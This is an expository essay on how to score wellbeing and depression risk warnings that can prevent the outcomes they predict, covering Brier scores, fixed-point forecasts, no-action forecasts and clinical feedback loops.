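# Wellbeing warnings that prevent what they predict, and how to score them

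## What a wellbeing warning is and why heeding it lowers its score

A wellbeing warning is a forecast, given to a person or to someone who can help them, that the person is likely to become unhappy, distressed or depressed. A family doctor gives one when she tells a patient that his answers to a questionnaire put him at high risk of depression within the year. A university gives one when it uses a statistical model to identify at-risk students from its records and gives their names to a counsellor. The aim is nearly always to prompt action, such as starting therapy or checking on the student. If that action prevents the unhappiness, the forecast will count as a miss when someone later compares it with the outcome.

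Machine learning researchers call it performative prediction when publishing a forecast changes the outcome it is about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the worry back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would set off activity that changed the economy it described. Some forecasts are self-fulfilling, meaning that they help to bring about what they predict. In one of Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's examples, a video service that expects a visitor to like a clip displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. Other forecasts are self-defeating because they cause the response that makes them wrong, as in their example of a traffic service that predicts an empty road and so sends drivers onto it. Frey (2017), in *Reactivity in Economic Science*, argues that the whole purpose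 of forecasting economic downturns is to provoke reactions that stop them from happening. Most wellbeing warnings have the same purpose, so a good one will often turn out wrong because people acted on it.

### What such a forecast can predict

"Unhappy" has to mean something that a person can check a year later, and researchers use several measures. Life satisfaction surveys use a single broad question, which Frey quotes as "Taken overall, how satisfied are you with the life you lead?" The K10, or Kessler Psychological Distress Scale, has ten questions about how often someone felt, for example, nervous, hopeless or worthless in the past month, with totals from 10 to 50. The PHQ-9 is a nine-question depression questionnaire covering the past two weeks, with totals from 0 to 27; clinicians commonly treat 10 or more as a sign of at least moderate depression. A diagnosed depressive episode is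 the strictest measure, because a clinician or a structured interview must establish that several symptoms have lasted at least two weeks.

These measures overlap but are not interchangeable. Someone can be thoroughly dissatisfied with life without being depressed. Most trials of such warnings have measured depression or distress, not life satisfaction. Every measure except the diagnosis also needs a cut-off for who counts as unhappy before a forecast such as "60% likely to be unhappy" has a yes-or-no outcome.

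### How to score a probability

If p is the forecast probability and the outcome y is 1 when the person becomes unhappy and 0 when they stay well, the squared error is (p − y)². The Brier score is the average squared error over all cases, and lower is better. Someone who hears "60%" adds (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 to the total if they become unhappy and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if they stay well. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised the score for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. He added the errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are double the modern ones.

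If everyone in a group has the same true risk q, the expected squared error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the squared gap between the forecast and the true risk, and a forecaster can remove it by stating q. The term q(1 − q) remains even then, because nobody knows which individuals will have the bad outcome. It is largest when the risk is 50% and falls to zero as the risk nears 0 or 100%.

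Calibration is a different property. A forecaster is calibrated if about 30% of the people she gives a 30% chance of becoming unhappy do become unhappy, and likewise for the other percentages she uses. This can only be checked across a group of people. *What every intensivist should know about prognostic scoring systems and risk-adjusted mortality* gives the example of 1,000 intensive-care patients with a predicted mortality of 90%. About 100 of them will live, which confirms the model. Calibration is also a fairly easy standard to meet. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who had said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42 on his scale. The actual forecasts, which partly distinguished wet periods from dry ones, scored better, at 0.19.

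Brier also worried about forecasters who hedge or pay more attention to the scoring system than to the weather. He wanted a score that would influence the forecaster "in no undesirable way". Such a score is now called a proper scoring rule. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome expects the best score by stating their true belief. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the first clear statement of the idea to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. In a letter about that paper, McCarthy (1981) described the problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he will reveal the probabilities he really believes. The formula shows that squared error is a proper scoring rule, because for any fixed q, (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q.

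All of this assumes that q stays fixed. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that McCarthy explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays for the forecast can influence the event. The assumption is safe for weather. As Frey puts it, a storm does not change course because meteorologists have predicted it, although people may get out of its way and so prevent the damage. A wellbeing warning is more like a forecast of the damage than of the storm.

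Without the assumption, proper scoring rules no longer guarantee honesty. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that for any strictly proper rule (one under which honesty is the only best answer in the ordinary case), there are situations in which exactly one forecast would come true but a different forecast earns a better expected score. They find that this is the normal case under fairly mild mathematical conditions. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, similarly shows that for yes-or-no events, a proper rule can give experts a reason to manipulate the world through their predictions.

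### A hundred people and a threshold

Suppose 100 people each have a 60% chance of being unhappy a year from now if nothing changes. A course of therapy would cut that risk to 20%, but it takes time and effort, so they will do it only if the published risk is at least 60%.

Suppose the forecaster publishes 60%. Everyone acts, and on average 20 people become unhappy instead of 60. Those 20 contribute 0.16 each to the total squared error and the 80 who stay well contribute 0.36 each, for an average of 0.32 per person. Now suppose she publishes 59%. Nobody acts, and on average 60 people become unhappy. The expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.41² + 0.4 × 0.59², or 0.24 per person. Lowering her forecast by one point reduces her error by a quarter and leaves 40 more people unhappy.

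| Published forecast | Do people act? | Unhappy, out of 100 | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Yes | 20 | 0.52 |
| 60% | Yes | 20 | 0.32 |
| 59% | No | 60 | 0.24 |
| 50% | No | 60 | 0.25 |
| 20% | No | 60 | 0.40 |

Any forecast from about 32% to 59% scores better than the warning that helped, so a forecaster could beat it without any skill by saying 50%. Brier mentioned an old objection to scoring weather forecasts at all, that the forecasts with the best scores may not be the most useful. That objection applies fully here.

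Half of the 0.32, or 0.16, comes from the gap between the 60% forecast and the final risk of 20%. The other half is the unavoidable part, q(1 − q), which has fallen from 0.24 at a risk of 60% because people who have acted are easier to predict than people who have not. A forecast of 20% would score 0.16, better than any row of the table, if everyone still went to therapy, but nobody goes to therapy in response to a 20% forecast.

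No other forecast would have come true either. Any forecast of 60% or more leads to a risk of 20%, so it is too high. Any forecast below 60% leads to a risk of 60%, so it is too low. The forecaster can get closer with 59.9% or 59.99%, but she can never match the true risk, and at those forecasts nobody gets any help. Boeken and colleagues describe the same problem with Covid-19. If policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases exceeds one half, and distancing always works, no forecast can be right. They note that some writers call this the prophet's dilemma.

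Adjusting forecasts to match past outcomes, the usual remedy for a poor record, makes things worse for the hundred people. Brier recommended such an adjustment after comparing 85 rain forecasts with the actual weather, and it is sensible advice for rain. But if 20 of the 100 people become unhappy one year, the forecaster lowers the risk to 20%. The next hundred then do nothing, and 60 become unhappy. She raises the risk back to 60%, and the hundred after that go to therapy, so her forecast is wrong by 40 points every year.

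This example depends on the sudden jump at 60%. If the response grows smoothly with the published risk, at least one forecast comes true when published, a result from the 1950s that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount. A real crowd would probably respond more smoothly than this one, since some people act on a 30% risk and others ignore a 90% risk. But an institution such as a clinic responds as abruptly as the hundred people if it refers everyone above a fixed cut-off, and many medical prediction models come with that kind of rule.

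### Heeded, or simply wrong

An auditor who sees only the record, 100 forecasts of 60% followed by 20 unhappy people, cannot tell which of two histories produced it. In one, the risk was 60% and therapy reduced it to 20%. In the other, the risk was 20% from the start, the model overstated it threefold, and therapy had no effect. The expected squared error is 0.32 in both, and the calibration looks equally bad. Recording who went to therapy does not help, because everyone went in both. The histories differ only in how many people would have become unhappy without the warning, 60 or 20, and nobody observed that number.

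A careful forecaster can therefore lose her reputation because people listened to her, while a careless one can always excuse a miss by saying that his warning worked. *Price as Focal Point (2026)*, a paper on prediction markets, describes how the first problem arises there. When a market puts 85% on one outcome and the other occurs, the confident number may have contributed by making the favourite's supporters complacent and alarming the other side, yet observers are tempted to call the result forecast error. The paper offers Brexit and the 2016 US presidential election as suggestive cases, but concedes that both are observational and that many other things contributed, so they could just as well be ordinary misses.

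Medicine has the same problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to a model's measured performance once clinicians act on it. Its main measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen person who did not, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and coin-tossing gives 0.5. If we add to the hundred people another hundred whose risk is 30% and who get no warning, the AUC is 0.65 before anyone acts. Once the high-risk group has gone to therapy, 20 of them are unhappy, compared with 30 of the others, and the AUC drops to 0.43, worse than coin-tossing, even though 40 people have been spared unhappiness. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such cases "beneficial self-defeating" and warn that a hospital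 that watches only the performance figures may withdraw a policy that was helping. But a falling AUC can also mean that the model never predicted well outside the data it came from.

Comparing the AUC before and after a model is introduced can sometimes show whether it helped or harmed patients. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' simplified setting, the model sorts patients into two groups, nobody received the treatment before, and the high-risk group now does. In that setting, a fall in the AUC means that the model helped and a rise means that it harmed, assuming nothing else changed. They regard this comparison as a way to find out afterwards whether a hospital did damage by skipping a proper test. They prefer a trial that randomly assigns which caregivers see the forecasts.

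### Forecasts that make themselves true

The reverse case is more troubling, because nothing in the score would prompt anyone to look into it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give a hypothetical example from cancer care. A medical centre wants to cut back on palliative radiotherapy, which has side effects, and decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour has been growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts poor survival for them and the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefit most from it. These patients now die even sooner, which widens the difference in survival between the two groups and raises the model's AUC.

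Similar loops occur in medicine and lending. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a rule that refuses ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is under 10%. Some of them might have survived with it, but their deaths then seem to justify the rule. *When Predictions Shape Reality (2026)* describes a lender that raises a borrower's interest rate because a model predicts default, and the extra cost causes the default. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* says that a system that learns from the results of its own decisions may entrench the error, and suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced.

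In a hypothetical version for wellbeing, 100 students each face a 60% risk of becoming unhappy with a counselling service's help and an 80% risk without it. A model overstates their risk at 80%. The service is short of places, assumes it can't help these students and gives the places to others, and 80 of the 100 become unhappy. The forecast was wrong when the model made it but perfectly calibrated by the end of the year. Its expected squared error is 0.16, half that of the warning that kept 40 people well.

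Checking calibration does not avoid this problem either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, in their simple setting, that if a model is calibrated on past patients and stays calibrated after clinicians start to act on it, then acting on it made no difference. Either the treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients on whom it had no effect. So if a warning is based on the histories of people whom nobody warned, staying perfectly calibrated after release is a bad sign. The theorem does not apply to a forecast that accounts for the response in advance, because such a forecast would not be calibrated on the past data.

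### Four views

There are four main views of what a wellbeing warning should contain and how to judge it. The first favors a fixed-point forecast, which equals the probability of the outcome once people have responded to it, wherever such a number exists. The second favors a no-action forecast, which gives the probability if nobody responded, so it would still be right to tell the hundred people 60% even if only 20 of them end up unhappy. The third favors action-indexed forecasts, which give both numbers, 60% without therapy and 20% with it. The fourth stops scoring forecasts against outcomes and instead rewards the forecaster according to how well people's lives go afterwards. The choice depends partly on evidence about whether warnings of depression change what happens to the people who get them, and whether hearing about a risk changes how people feel even if they do nothing about it.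 It also depends on whether anyone can check a forecast for the course that a person did not take, and whether a machine scored on accuracy would learn to output 59%.

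## The view that a forecast should include people's response

A forecaster who knows that people will react to her warning could predict their reaction too. She would publish the risk that remains after people have heard the number and responded to it, and anyone could score her as usual, by comparing her forecasts with what happened.

This view has several advantages. The forecast can be taken literally. If a forecaster gives people a 43% chance of becoming unhappy and 43 in 100 of them do, she was right. Nobody has to estimate how many would have become unhappy without a warning. And a careless forecaster can't excuse a miss by saying that the warning worked, because the forecast was supposed to account for its effect.

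All of this requires a number that stays true after people react to it, and for decades it was unclear whether one existed.

### Morgenstern's regress and the replies of 1954

Morgenstern thought the problem was fatal for economic forecasts. In his 1928 thesis he compared it to Sherlock Holmes fleeing Moriarty by train. If Holmes travels to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work that out too, so Holmes should go to Dover after all, and so on without end. A public forecaster faces the same regress. If she corrects her forecast for the public's reaction, the public will react to the corrected forecast, which then needs its own correction. Morgenstern believed this set social forecasts apart from forecasts of nature. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) recounts how critics of the unity of science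 used such arguments to separate social science from physics.

Two papers replied in 1954. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) dealt with market prices, and Herbert Simon's paper dealt with election forecasts, which can win votes for the favourite (a bandwagon effect) or for the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because the forecaster keeps them to herself. They asked when a public prediction will come true despite the changes it causes. They and Simon both concluded that such a prediction exists whenever the outcome has an upper and a lower limit and varies continuously with the prediction. According to Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social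 prediction are those of private prediction, so someone who can forecast a market price in private can, in principle, also forecast it in public.

### Why a gradual response guarantees a right answer

Let F be the published risk and R(F) the risk that results from publishing it. A fixed-point forecast is one for which R(F) = F. We can see why one must exist by following the gap R(F) − F as F goes from 0 to 100%.

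At F = 0 the gap is zero or positive, because no risk can be below zero. At F = 100% it is zero or negative, because no risk can be above 100%. If R changes continuously, without jumps, the gap does too, so it must be zero for at least one forecast, and that forecast comes true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a square that has the published risk along the bottom and the resulting risk up the side. Nobody can draw a line from the left edge to the right edge without either touching the diagonal or lifting the pencil.

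A threshold makes the gap discontinuous. With the sharp cut-off at 60%, the gap jumps from just above zero to minus 40 points without ever being zero.

The argument shows that at least one fixed point exists. There is only one if people heed warnings, so that a higher forecast never leads to a higher risk, because R then falls or stays level as F rises and the two can be equal only once. There may be several if forecasts discourage people or deprive them of help. For the students whom the counselling service turned away, the forecast of 80% came true. A forecast of 60% would have got them counselling and also come true, but it would have scored worse on squared error.

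### The hundred people, responding gradually

Suppose again that 100 people each have a 60% risk of becoming unhappy, which therapy would cut to 20%. This time some of them worry easily and others hardly at all, and the share who go to therapy equals the published risk. The resulting average risk is

R(F) = 0.6(1 − F) + 0.2F = 0.6 − 0.4F.

Setting this equal to F gives 1.4F = 0.6, so the fixed point is about 43%. If the forecaster publishes 43%, about 43 people go to therapy and about 43 become unhappy.

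| Published forecast | People who act | Unhappy, out of 100 | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 52 | 0.352 |
| 42.9% (fixed point) | 43 | 43 | 0.245 |
| 44.4% (lowest error) | 44 | 42 | 0.244 |
| 60% | 60 | 36 | 0.288 |
| 80% | 80 | 28 | 0.472 |

A forecast of 60%, the true risk for anyone who does nothing, would leave 36 people unhappy instead of 43, but it would worsen the forecaster's squared error from 0.245 to 0.288.

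The fixed point does not have the lowest error either. Putting R(F) into the formula for expected squared error gives 1.8F² − 1.6F + 0.6, which is smallest at a forecast of 44.4%. At that forecast, 42.2% of people become unhappy, so the forecaster is about two points too high. This gap adds very little to her expected error, and the extra person or two who go to therapy move the average risk further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict.

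The difference is trivial here and happens to help people, but it can also harm them. If the risks were 90% without therapy and 50% with it, the fixed point would be 64.3% and the forecast with the lowest error would be 61.1%. A forecaster who wanted the best score would then warn people slightly less, and about one more person in every hundred would become unhappy. Ordinary scoring in this example therefore favours a forecast close to the fixed point but not exactly at it, as the proof by Oesterheld and colleagues suggests it would.

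### Finding the number

A right answer exists, but a forecaster may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera objects that the forecaster would have to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe her, and that each degree of belief has its own fixed point. If the hundred people were half as responsive, so that a forecast of 60% sent only 30 of them to therapy, the fixed point would be 50%. If they were twice as responsive, it would be 33%. Palacio-Vera's own model doesn't need this knowledge in some cases, but these are situations such as traffic jams, where people act on what they expect others to do and revise their expectations after mistakes.

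A forecaster can get round the problem by publishing each year's result as the next year's forecast. If she starts by publishing 60% and sees 36% become unhappy, she publishes 36% the next year. The results in the following years are 45.6%, 41.8% and 43.3%. Each miss is 40% as large as the one before, so her forecasts soon nearly match the results. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a more general theorem that repeatedly retraining a machine learning model leads to a stable one if the data do not respond too strongly to the model, given some conditions on how the developer measures error.

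With a stronger response, the method fails even though a fixed point exists. Suppose nobody acts on a forecast below 40%, everybody acts on one above 50%, and the share rises steadily in between. A forecast of 44% would come true. But a forecaster who starts at 60% sees 20%, publishes 20%, sees 60%, and keeps alternating between the two, just as she would with a sharp threshold.

The cosmologist John D. Barrow also disputed the continuity assumption. In a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, he wrote that Brouwer's theorem, the general result on which Simon relied, can't be applied to discrete systems such as choices. He is right that choices are discrete, but the resulting error can be too small to matter. If each of the hundred people has a personal cut-off, one at 1%, one at 2% and so on, a forecast of 43% sends 43 of them to therapy and leaves a risk of 42.8%. A forecast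 just under 43% sends 42 and leaves 43.2%. Neither forecast is exactly true, but each is off by only about a fifth of a point. Barrow's objection is much stronger for a single clinic with a single cut-off. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a separate difficulty for markets. Even in economies that are otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

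### Calibration by lottery

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, removes the need for continuity by letting the forecaster randomise. This matters because, as he notes, school counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted probability falls below a fixed threshold.

Suppose each of the hundred people goes to therapy only if they hear a forecast of 50% or more. Any forecast below 50% then leads to a risk of 60%, and any other forecast leads to 20%, so no single forecast comes within ten points of the truth. But the forecaster could tell 75 people, chosen at random, 49.9% and the rest 50%. Of the first 75, 45 become unhappy, and of the other 25, 5 do. The total is 50 out of 100, almost exactly what she told them.

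Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always find forecasts like these, however people respond, and without knowing the response function in advance. The proof uses an existing type of algorithm that makes one forecast at a time and uses each outcome to correct any tendency to run too high or too low. These algorithms keep the average error small even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, so they also work when the public merely reacts. Running the algorithm for n rounds produces n slightly different forecasting rules, and the forecaster picks one at random for each new person. The calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many people. The method can also keep forecasts calibrated within chosen subgroups, such as first-year students.

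This answers Morgenstern, and Palacio-Vera's worry about what the forecaster must know. But it would be slow for wellbeing, because an algorithm that needs each outcome before making the next forecast would have to wait a year every time. "Calibrated" is also a weaker claim here than it seems. An auditor who separated people told 49.9% from people told 50% would find that 60% of one group and 20% of the other became unhappy. The forecasts pass only if the auditor's tests treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike.

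The lottery is also hard to defend to the 75 people who went without therapy because of it. Telling everyone 50% would have left 20 people unhappy instead of 50. The squared error would have been practically the same, because a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

### Stable forecasts and optimal ones

Researchers on performative prediction have two names for what a forecaster might aim at. Write L(a | b) for the expected squared error of forecast a when b is the forecast that people actually heard. A forecast f is performatively stable if

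L(f | f) ≤ L(h | f) for every rival forecast h.

In other words, no rival would have done better on the outcomes that f brought about. It is performatively optimal if

L(f | f) ≤ L(h | h) for every rival h,

where each rival faces the outcomes that it would itself have brought about. Among the hundred people who respond gradually, 43% is stable and 44.4% is optimal. If the forecaster published 44.4%, a statistician who looked at the results would point out that 42.2% would have fitted them better, and so 44.4% is not stable.

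Stability is easy to check with the data already available, but optimality is hard to check because data from one forecast generally don't show how people would have responded to another. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. They also distinguish between reducing error by learning, which means fitting the world as it is, and by steering, which means moving the world to a state that is easier to predict, as going from 43% to 44.4% does to a small degree.

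Perdomo shows that for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, forecasts that pass a suitable set of calibration tests are also stable. He then constructs a case in which such forecasts are about as bad as possible. Everyone is alike, and the probability of the bad outcome is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast therefore matches the resulting probability. But if a forecaster tells half the people 50% and the other half slightly more, 51% of the first group and 49% of the second will become unhappy, for an average of 50%.

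These forecasts are calibrated, with the same proviso about tests that treat similar forecasts alike. They are also useless, because everybody hears practically the same number and so the forecasts explain none of the variation in who becomes unhappy. Their squared error is about 0.25, the highest any forecast in this example could have. A forecaster who told everyone 0% would have an error of 0.01, because only one person in a hundred would become unhappy.

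Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as forecast them. But his example also shows the danger of steering for accuracy alone. Telling everyone 100% would also have an error of 0.01, with 99 people in a hundred unhappy, so the two forecasts score equally on squared error. People in the example follow the forecast, whereas most wellbeing warnings aim to make people defy it. With the hundred gradual responders, the fixed point has nearly the lowest error available. The example proves that calibration alone guarantees very little, but it doesn't show that fixed-point forecasts usually do badly.

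### What a person learns from "43%"

The more serious problem with this view is that the forecast can mislead the person who hears it. Of the hundred people who hear 43%, the 43 who go to therapy end up with a risk of 20%, and the 57 who stay at home keep a risk of 60%. The published figure is the average across both groups and is nobody's actual risk. A woman deciding whether to go couldn't learn from it how much therapy might help her, and if she took it as her risk without therapy, she would underestimate that risk by 17 percentage points.

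The number also depends on how readily the people around her heed warnings, and it falls as they become more responsive. She would hear 50% if they were half as responsive and 33% if they were twice as responsive, although her own prospects with and without therapy would be the same in each case.

The forecaster could explain that the figure allows for the usual number of people who seek help, but her listener would then have to undo the allowance to get the number she wanted. Ludwig von Mises observed in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* that people often consult forecasters because they want to avoid possible bad events. Such people need to know what will happen if they do not try to avoid them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* reports a related objection from Khosrowi, who uses the term "mitigation view" for the approach in which modellers predict the response and adjust the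 forecast for it. He argues that this may deny people the benefits that a forecast's influence can bring. Among the hundred people, the benefit is the seven who would have stayed well had they heard 60%.

For other purposes, the forecast should include people's response. A university counselling service deciding how many staff to hire needs to know how many students will actually become unhappy and how many will ask for therapy. If students are going to hear 43%, then 43 in every hundred will become unhappy and 43 will ask for therapy, so a budget based on 60 unhappy students would be far too large. If the service can treat only 30 in every hundred students, the fixed point rises to 48%, because 48 will ask for therapy and 18 of them won't get it.

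But the service can plan with a different number from the one it gives students. It can tell them that their risk is 60% if they do nothing, and privately expect 60 of them to ask for therapy and 36 to become unhappy. That expectation is a private prediction in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense as long as the service does not publish it or use it to change the number of places. Anyone can score it against outcomes in the usual way, and the service does not have to soften its warning to make the prediction accurate.

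## The view that a warning should state what happens if nothing is done

A no-action forecast isn't adjusted for other people's behaviour, so nobody has to undo an adjustment. The forecaster tells each of the hundred people that their risk is "60% if nothing changes", which stays true even if they go to therapy and stay well.

The number doesn't depend on how the public reacts, so it is the same whether a person's neighbours rush to therapy or never go. The sharp threshold at 60%, which left no forecast able to come true, is therefore no longer a problem. In principle, squared error also rewards the forecaster once more for stating what she believes, because the published number doesn't change the risk among people who do nothing. In practice, everybody may act, and then there is nobody to score her on unless she has withheld the forecast from some people chosen at random.

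Statisticians call this a prediction under intervention, meaning a forecast of what would happen if a person's treatment or behaviour were set to a stated value, which here is "no action". Let y be what happens to a person, y⁰ what would happen if they took no action, and x what the forecaster knows about them. An ordinary forecast is the probability that y = 1 given x, and a no-action forecast is the probability that y⁰ = 1 given x. Nobody ever observes y⁰ for a person who acts.

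Many people already read a risk score as the risk if nothing is done. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, point out that doctors who use a score to decide who should start a treatment assume it gives the risk without that treatment, but often it doesn't.

### Without treatment, under usual care, or in old records

These risks can differ widely in kidney disease. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, used the records of 2,045 Dutch patients who had started dialysis, some of whom later received a transplant. For a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, they estimated the chance of dying within ten years at 59–62% if nobody received transplants, depending on the method, and at about 43% if doctors went on allocating transplants as they had in recent years. A patient needs the higher figure, the risk without treatment, to understand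 how much a transplant matters, but the lower one, the risk under usual care, to plan his finances.

A model built from old records gives the risk under whatever care those people received, which may no longer be usual. Suppose that before anyone issued warnings, 30 of every 100 people like ours went to therapy. If those 30 were typical of the group, 48 in every 100 became unhappy (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20), and the model will give everyone a risk of 48%. That is too low for a person who does nothing, whose risk is 60%, and too high for a town where half of such people now go to therapy and the average risk is 40%.

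People who never have therapy are seldom typical of the whole group, so discarding the 30 who went would usually bias the estimate. If the risk without therapy was 60% for the whole group but 90% for those 30, because they were in the worst trouble, then the other 70 had an average risk of 47%. An estimate based only on those 70 would be too low for the group.

*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of this from a model of heart disease and stroke built from the records of over 400,000 New Zealanders. The model estimates a five-year risk of 11% for a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the estimate to 8%, as though the tablets were harming her. This is probably because doctors prescribed them to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises the risk by itself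 and which the model left out. A model built only from people who took no medication would also have estimated about 8%, and so given her the same bad reason to stop taking the tablets.

Researchers often don't state which risk they mean. The Dutch team looked at 16 models of death among dialysis patients. For five models, researchers stopped following patients at transplant, which aims to estimate the risk of death without a transplant, but they didn't explain this. For three, they counted deaths after a transplant, for another three they excluded transplant patients, and for the remaining five they didn't report what they had done.

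### How a model learns that the people it warned were safe

Good medical care can make a model badly underestimate the risk patients would face without it. In the 1990s researchers built models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, hoping that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. The models rated patients who also had asthma as low-risk. Van Geloven and Keogh's team explain that these patients had often received intensive hospital care, which was why so many of them survived. A hospital that relied on the models might have sent home the patients who most needed that care.

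In that case doctors had spotted the danger themselves, but a warning system can produce the same error in its own records. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. When the predicted risk is high, staff give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure holds. A later comparison of forecasts with outcomes makes the model appear to have overstated the risk. Retraining the model on those outcomes then makes it wrongly rate patients with the same warning signs as safe.

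Lenert, Matheny and Walsh gave the problem its usual name in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019). They observed that the more a model and the treatment it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to deteriorate.

We can follow a retraining cycle with two groups of 100 people, one with a 60% risk and the other with a 30% risk. A clinic has 100 therapy places and gives them to whichever group has the higher forecast. Everyone offered a place accepts, and therapy cuts each person's risk by two thirds. Each year a developer retrains the forecasting model on the previous year's results.

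| Year | Forecast, first group | Forecast, second group | Who gets therapy | Unhappy, first group | Unhappy, second group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | First group | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | Second group | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| 3 | 60% | 10% | First group | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The year 1 forecasts are correct about what would happen without action, and the therapy places go to the people who benefit most. But after a year of therapy the first group looks safer than the second, so the clinic stops helping them, and 20 more people become unhappy than in the year before. The forecasts then return to what they were in year 1, and the cycle repeats.

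Retraining on all past years instead of only the latest makes the mistake less common but doesn't eliminate it. In the long run, the clinic gives the places to the wrong group about one year in six, because at that rate both groups average about 27% unhappy in the records.

This cycle corrects itself because people who get no therapy reveal their real risk, but a cycle in which predictions help cause the outcomes they predict may not. In the intensive-care paper's ECMO example, retraining the model on the deaths of patients who were refused the machine lowers the predicted chance of survival for similar patients from 9% to zero.

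The damage can also spread to other models. Researchers ran a simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions, with models that predicted death or kidney injury. They found that a model in use may impair other models as well as itself, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Similarly, a university's successful depression warnings could distort the records used for a separate model that predicts who will drop out. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, which describes the same simulation, stresses the need to track people whom predictions have affected.

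A no-action forecaster needs that record, and she also needs to know how much the response reduced the risk. For this reason, Lenert and colleagues recommend building the treatment into the model and warn that refitting alone may not be the best answer. If she knows that the first group had therapy, and trials have shown that therapy cuts risk by two thirds, she can work back from 20% with therapy to 60% without it. Sperrin and colleagues commend a version of this method that other researchers applied to statins, but caution that the trial result may not apply to everyone. If therapy only halved the risk for this group, their risk without it would be 40%, but she would keep telling them 60%.

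### The dispute in the *British Journal of Psychiatry*

Few psychiatric models make this kind of correction, and in 2025 psychiatrists disagreed about how much that matters. Rajeev Krishnadas and colleagues concluded in the *British Journal of Psychiatry* that models which fail to capture cause and effect "may be futile at best and actively harmful at worse". Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel called this overstated and misleading in *Precision psychiatry* (2025), a commentary in the same journal.

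They argue that a risk estimate can guide care without showing what would change the risk. If a treatment is known to work on average, it makes sense to offer it first to the people at highest risk. This argument holds when the treatment lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion. For example, a therapy that cuts risk by two thirds lowers a 60% risk by 40 percentage points but a 30% risk by only 20, so a clinic that ranks people correctly by risk also ranks them by benefit.

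Seyedsalehi and colleagues also defend forecasts of risk under usual care, which can identify people whom usual care is failing. Their example is OxMIV, a tool that estimates the chance that a person with severe mental illness will commit a violent offence within a year. A clinician might respond to a high score with more frequent visits, treatment for drug use or help with unstable housing. The score doesn't show which of these to choose, but it shows who needs a closer look. They agree that a clinician choosing between treatments needs causal methods, but add that these depend on assumptions nobody can test, such as having measured everything that affects both who gets treatment and how they fare.

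Krishnadas, Leighton and Jones (2026), in a reply also titled *Precision psychiatry*, call this "actuarial triage" and say it is not personalised medicine. They imagine two patients who each have an 80% risk that antipsychotic drugs will give them metabolic syndrome, a cluster of problems such as raised blood sugar and blood fats. One would do well if doctors concentrated on his blood fats, while the other would hardly improve unless they dealt with his blood sugar. A doctor could not tell the two apart from their scores. The score also makes little difference to the advice, since a doctor would recommend exercise and a healthy diet at 20% as well as at 80%.

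Their more serious criticism is that such models can do harm. If high-risk patients in the records did well because they received crisis support, lithium or clozapine, a model may predict that similar patients will do well, and a clinic may then withhold those treatments from them.

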